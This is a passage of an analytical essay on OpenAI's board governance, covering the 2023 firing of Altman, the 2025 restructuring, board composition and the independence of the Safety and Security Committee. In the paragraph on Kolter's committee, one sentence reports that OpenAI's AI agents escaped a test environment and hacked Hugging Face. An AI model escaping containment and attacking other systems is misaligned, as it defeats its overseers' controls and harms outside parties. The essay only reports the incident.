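One remedy in the chapter is to tie employees' shares to safety goals. However, someone would have to measure safety, and the danger might appear only years after the shares had paid out. The chapter concludes that if the public believes AI is seriously dangerous, it should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

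Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, conclude that OpenAI's combination of nonprofit and business did not work. They point out that Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 amid wider departures over safety. They propose that state law require every AI startup to have a board committee of three independent safety experts, modelled on the audit committees of listed companies. The committee would recommend a compliance framework, require regular audits and build a structure for holding management to account.

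Such a committee could receive the reports described in the fourth lesson, and its members would understand them. But it would mostly make recommendations to the rest of the board, which in a typical startup answers to investors. Fan and Nguyen say the committee would make safety a priority "for the benefit of the shareholders". That works only if safety benefits shareholders, and OpenAI's founders chose a charity because they feared it might not.

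Leff is more hopeful about charities. He considers the board's power to remove Altman over Microsoft's objections the clearest evidence that the structure was legally proper. He still thinks that disinterested directors with a duty to a social mission offer the best chance of protecting it. He concedes that the quick reversal may show that the control test depends too much on who sits on the board and too little on who has the power, but notes that the directors may also have changed their minds about what was best.

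Robert Weissman, the president of Public Citizen, drew a much harsher conclusion from the same events. He argued that the business had prevailed in a conflict that the law required the nonprofit to win. He asked California to investigate and, if the business now controlled its parent, to dissolve the nonprofit and give the value of its assets to other charities. He had a precedent in Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary. The state made it give more than $3.2 billion to health foundations. But a single defeat, under the threat of mass resignations, does not prove that the business had taken permanent control. Leff's test of formal control, on the other hand, is too lenient, since a board could pass it while agreeing to everything management wanted.

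### The October 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to resolve the tension by separating the business, which a public benefit corporation would run, from the nonprofit, which would fund work in areas such as health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected to the nonprofit's loss of control. OpenAI changed the plan, and in October 2025 the attorneys general agreed not to oppose it. The table is based on a comparison by Not For Private Gain.

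| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the business | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints and can remove the business's directors; can halt releases |
| Special right to govern artificial general intelligence | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the business grows tenfold |

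The nonprofit's directors still owe their duties to the mission and its public beneficiaries, as an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) confirms. Because the business is a public benefit corporation, Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects. On safety and security, however, they may consider only the mission. This rule puts part of the seventh lesson into the company's legal documents, but for a narrower set of decisions than before. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, for example, where profit and mission may also conflict.

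The nonprofit exercises its safety powers through a Safety and Security Committee. The committee can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, which is more than Fan and Nguyen ask for. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the business's board meetings but may not be a member of that board. The nonprofit must also approve any change to the business's mission and any sale of its material assets. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or of mission. Disputes over the agreement go to a court in San Francisco. The attorney general previously had only a general duty to enforce and can now check whether specific promises are kept.

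Critics doubt that the nonprofit will use these powers. Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors tried to assert their authority, although the outcome supports his doubts. In the Tufts Now interview, Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies the accountability of mission-driven organisations, objects that OpenAI has dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement and is no longer committed to safety. The claim that it is no longer committed goes too far, given the mission-only rule for safety decisions. But most directors sit on both boards, so the people who must apply that rule also have to pursue a return for shareholders.

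The nonprofit also has a new financial temptation, because it is entitled to extra shares only if the business grows tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worries that this could bias the committee towards releasing models quickly. The group wants the attorneys general to require written records, made at the time of each important safety decision, showing that the committee considered only the mission. Peregrine and his co-authors asked for much the same kind of record in January 2024, when no outside official was checking whether OpenAI's board kept one.

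## Communication, independence and the new board

In their essay on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Peregrine, Louthian and Elson offer no lesson on how OpenAI's board announced the firing, whether its directors were independent or experienced enough, or who should have replaced them. Their closest advice on communication is that boards should confirm with "all constituents" that directors have a duty to monitor the chief executive. That is useful in quiet times, but a board that has just dismissed someone has to explain a particular decision. Other governance commentators said a good deal about how OpenAI's directors explained theirs.

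### Announcing the firing

The board published its short blog post on a Friday afternoon. MacLellan (2023), in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, counted the timing among the board's errors. Her other four were an odd structure, a small and inexperienced board, a chairman who was left out of the decision, and investors who heard too late. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management scholar at Santa Clara University, told her the timing "just looks fishy." Companies release news at the end of the week to bury it, Pozner said, but this rarely works now. The Friday release also left no time for conversations that might have reassured employees.

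Over the weekend, the company sent employees a second statement that attributed the firing to a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board. It ruled out malfeasance and any problem with OpenAI's finances, business, safety or security. In *Voice of the CEO*, Pugliese (2023), who heads the Institute of Internal Auditors, thought the damage had already been done. He suggested that better communication between directors and senior executives might have made the firing unnecessary.

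The second statement was fairly accurate, since WilmerHale later ruled out much the same causes. But it may have made the directors' position worse. Employees who had spent the weekend imagining fraud or a dangerous discovery learned there had been neither, and the remaining explanations sounded too minor to justify firing Altman. The directors could have quoted Sutskever's memo, but much of it was unchecked, and quoting it might have exposed Murati as its main source. These were understandable reasons to say little and good reasons to investigate before announcing anything.

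MacLellan accepts that the board had no obligation to consult investors, but thinks it lost public support by surprising them. Glass Lewis, which advises shareholders on how to vote, made a similar complaint in *OpenAI and the Value of Governance* (2023), saying that an investor that owns almost half of a business would normally expect to hear about material developments. Nadella said Microsoft had no relationship with the nonprofit's board, yet he reportedly led the talks about Altman's return.

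The board could have given Microsoft a few hours' notice without surrendering any of the authority that Peregrine and his co-authors defend, because a board can tell an investor what it has decided without asking permission. Consulting Microsoft would have been harder to reconcile with the essay, since the directors would have been asking a company with billions of dollars at stake to help decide what a charity's mission required.

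### How the board shrank

OpenAI had nine directors at the start of 2023 and six by the autumn. Loeber pieced together the board's history from tax filings and archived web pages the day after the firing, and lists three departures. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, left in January, citing possible conflicts with his investments. Shivon Zilis left in March without a public explanation, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left in July to run for president. OpenAI did not replace any of them. In a comment beneath Loeber's essay, a reader citing The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal blames the vacancies on a stalemate over nominations.

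Loeber thinks the firing would have been less likely if even one of the three had stayed. If all three had stayed, the board would have had nine members, and the four directors who dismissed Altman would have needed a fifth vote. But four votes would still have been a majority on a board of seven, so a single extra director could have saved Altman only by persuading one of the four to change their vote.

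The departures also raised the executives' share of the seats from a third to a half, because everyone who left was an outsider. Trautman and Foster (2025), in *Sam Altman, OpenAI, and the Importance of Corporate Governance*, an article in a Case Western Reserve University law journal, find it "impossible to justify" the failure to recruit experienced directors in the months before the crisis. They disclose that one of them has spent decades promoting good corporate governance, which no doubt influences their judgement. They also write that three independent directors fired Altman, which omits Sutskever's vote and makes the firing look more like a revolt of outsiders against management than it was.

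*OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, an article in the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, places more of the blame on whoever chose the directors, probably the founders. It argues that the board was "set up to fail", partly because the outside directors had agreed to oversee a simple nonprofit and ended up overseeing a large business as well. That fits D'Angelo and McCauley, who had both joined by the end of 2018, but not Toner, who joined in September 2021, two years after OpenAI created the capped-profit subsidiary.

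### Independence and experience

Directors may be independent of investors but not of management, and they may be independent of both without being effective. OpenAI's old board did much better on some of these three measures than on others.

OpenAI's board had no investors among its members, which made it more independent of them than almost any other board in Silicon Valley. The experts MacLellan interviewed disagreed about whether such a structure could ever have worked. Jason Schloetzer of Georgetown University thought it sensible given OpenAI's original strategy, but suspected that the pressure to make money had become too great. Putting investors on the board would have relieved that pressure by giving in to it, and would have made the essay's seventh lesson, about loyalty to the mission, harder to follow.

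The board was much less independent of management. Because the chairman was an executive, the directors planned the firing without him. Evan Epstein, who teaches at UC Law San Francisco, expressed disbelief at this when he spoke to MacLellan. An outside chair could have called the meeting openly. The essay's first two lessons depend on this kind of independence, since executives are badly placed to supervise the chief executive they report to.

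Loeber points to other conflicts. D'Angelo was developing Poe, a chat platform that used some of OpenAI's technology and partly competed with the company. McCauley and Toner both sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Loeber does not accuse anyone of acting on these interests. Poe was an ordinary commercial conflict, and it gave D'Angelo reason to at least stay out of some decisions. The advisory posts are less troubling, because a charity concerned with safe AI might well recruit directors from such organisations, but they meant that two of the three outside directors probably saw the risks in much the same way.

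The critics largely agree about experience. Laurie Yoler, an investor who has sat on more than 25 boards, told MacLellan that directors need to know how to handle large partners, employees and conflicts of interest, none of which requires expertise in the company's technology. Pugliese wanted people with backgrounds in audit, finance, risk management and compliance. Glass Lewis called the board "narrow-but-deep", which suited a research charity but looked too narrow once ChatGPT had turned OpenAI into a major business.

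This criticism is the most convincing because Sutskever also made it at trial. It supports the essay's third lesson, on the quality of board decisions. But business experience did not guarantee a better decision, since D'Angelo, who ran Quora and had been Facebook's chief technology officer, voted with the others.

A day before the essay appeared, the National Association of Corporate Directors published *The OpenAI Governance Crisis*, in which Bonime-Blanc (2024) wrote that reform starts with "a properly arrayed and diverse board". She suggested Mozilla, where a foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox browser, as a model. But OpenAI already had a nonprofit in control of a business, and unlike Mozilla, it also had outside investors who had put in billions of dollars.

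### Rebuilding the board

The new board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo had more experience, but it soon drew criticism too. MacLellan (2023), in *3 problems with the new OpenAI board*, objected that its members were all white men, that it lacked important expertise and that it was too small. VentureBeat reported that Altman promised in the formal announcement that the three directors would build "a board of diverse perspectives".

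Two recruitment specialists told MacLellan what the new board lacked. Greg Lau wanted directors who understood AI and the debate about its future. Patricia Lenkov wanted legal, cybersecurity and governance expertise, people from other parts of the world, and enough members to avoid groupthink. Both wanted a proper succession plan. Lenkov also thought the directors should reassure employees by communicating "their unequivocal support for Sam Altman". That advice conflicts with the essay's second lesson, because the board had just promised an independent review of the firing, and directors who pledged such support would have prejudged it.

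In March 2024, OpenAI appointed three women to its board: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Altman rejoined the board at the same time. OpenAI also created new board committees, including one for mission and strategy.

| | Directors | OpenAI executives among them | Changes |
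|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 9 | 3 | |
| Just before the firing | 6 | 3 | Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had left |
| End of November 2023 | 3 | 0 | Only D'Angelo stayed; Taylor and Summers joined |
| March 2024 | 7 | 1 | Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo joined; Altman returned |
| June 2026 | 8 | 1 | Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone and Adebayo Ogunlesi had joined; Summers and Simo had left |
| September 2026 | 11 | 1 | David Vélez, Robin Vince and Paul Christiano joined |

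These appointments slowly met most of the objections. Kolter is a computer scientist who works on AI, and Nakasone is a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced the appointments of Vélez, the Colombian founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Vince, the chief executive of the American bank BNY. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, took the two appointments as a sign that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, perhaps in 2027.

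According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano joined its board and its Safety and Security Committee in September, but is only a non-voting observer on the business's board. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of matters involving OpenAI.

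### The same people on two boards

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors, all except Christiano and Kolter, also sit on the board of the public benefit corporation. OpenAI says it arranged this "to avoid fragmented governance". Two boards with different members might give executives conflicting instructions, but the Foundation could settle a serious dispute because it can replace the company's directors at any time.

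Before the restructuring, EyesOnOpenAI argued against the overlap on the grounds that when the same people lead a nonprofit and a business, outsiders can't easily tell whose interests they are serving, Nonprofit Quarterly reported. The Economic Security Project describes EyesOnOpenAI as an advocacy coalition of more than 60 California civic groups. The attorneys general accepted part of its argument. The Delaware Department of Justice required that, within a year, at least two directors serve only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano's appointment met the deadline about six weeks early. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy website, grades OpenAI as having met the minimum requirements "but not the intent".

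The wording partly supports the critics. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) calls for "at least one current NFP director" (a director of the nonprofit) to join Kolter in serving only on its board. OpenAI's own website said a second director would "transition" to that role. Both phrases suggest that someone already on the company's board would step down from it. OpenAI instead recruited a newcomer, so no sitting director had to give up a seat. Delaware's wording allows this, and even *OpenAI Report Card* counts the condition as met.

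A related dispute is over which directors count as independent. In 2023, OpenAI stressed that its independent directors had no equity in the company. The agreement with California instead requires that a majority of the company's board not be employees or managers, and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. The board decides whether its own members meet this test, which applies "in the determination of the PBC Board". By June 2026, OpenAI described everyone on the Foundation's board except Altman as independent.

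*Not For Private Gain* (2026) asks OpenAI to disclose the standard it applies, in an update by staff of the advocacy groups Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Vélez and Vince run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner, and that D'Angelo owns shares in the chip company Cerebras, which has a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. Such ties are common among successful executives and do not show that anyone voted improperly. But a published standard would let outsiders judge them, and OpenAI has weaker grounds than most companies for asking to be trusted on this point.

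Investors still cannot choose the company's directors. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation appoints the directors through special Class N shares and would keep that power even if it sold its 26% stake. Bracy campaigned for California's intervention and wants the federal securities regulator to examine the arrangement. The difficulty now is that nine directors sit on both boards and have dual duties. The agreement requires them to train annually on these duties, but the company's own compliance chief helps provide the training.

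Kolter's record is the best evidence that a director who sits only on the nonprofit's board can make a difference. He testified at the Musk trial that his committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that nobody had pushed back. But Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. It also could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier safety failures before July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Part-time directors without staff depend on management for information, whichever board they sit on.

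INSEAD Knowledge suggests a cleaner separation between financial benefit and voting control. The Robert Bosch Foundation is funded by dividends from the engineering group Bosch, while a separate trust controls the votes attached to the foundation's shares. A similar arrangement would remove the financial temptation for the people with the votes, though they would still have to rely on the company for information.

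### Which lessons apply elsewhere

Some lessons of the crisis apply more widely than others. Glass Lewis thought OpenAI's structure and altruistic mission limited what other companies could learn from it. Peregrine, Louthian and Elson begin by saying that their lessons apply across industries, to businesses and nonprofits alike. They end more cautiously, describing a "unique governance lesson" that is especially relevant to ventures combining altruism with investment.

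Their points about the board's authority, monitoring the chief executive and reversing decisions would apply equally to a bank or a car maker, and so would their advice to understand a legal structure before adopting it. The practical risks would differ, however. Where shareholders elect the directors, a board has a strong reason to explain itself to the largest investors, and the lack of that pressure at OpenAI probably made it easier for the board to overlook Microsoft. The lesson on AI risk matters most where a company's use of AI could do serious harm, and the warning about employee revolts matters most where staff are hard to replace.

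The lessons on charitable purpose depend on OpenAI's structure, but they would be familiar to the hospital systems that Peregrine advised. Part of the seventh lesson also applies to companies that are not charities. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, who compare OpenAI and Anthropic with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. In all three, investors supply money but do not have the final say on how to balance profit against a social purpose. The tax lesson does not apply to Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's, which are not charities, but their directors also have to decide how much profit to give up for a purpose.

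Almost any board could use most of the advice missing from the essay, such as checking its evidence, preparing an explanation, warning a major partner and filling its vacancies. Bonime-Blanc infers that governance as poor as OpenAI's is "probably commonplace" at other technology companies, but one case is not enough evidence for that. The advice to give large investors a place on the board transfers least well. This is normal at a start-up, but at OpenAI it would have given a vote on the mission to the people whose influence the founders had designed the structure to limit.
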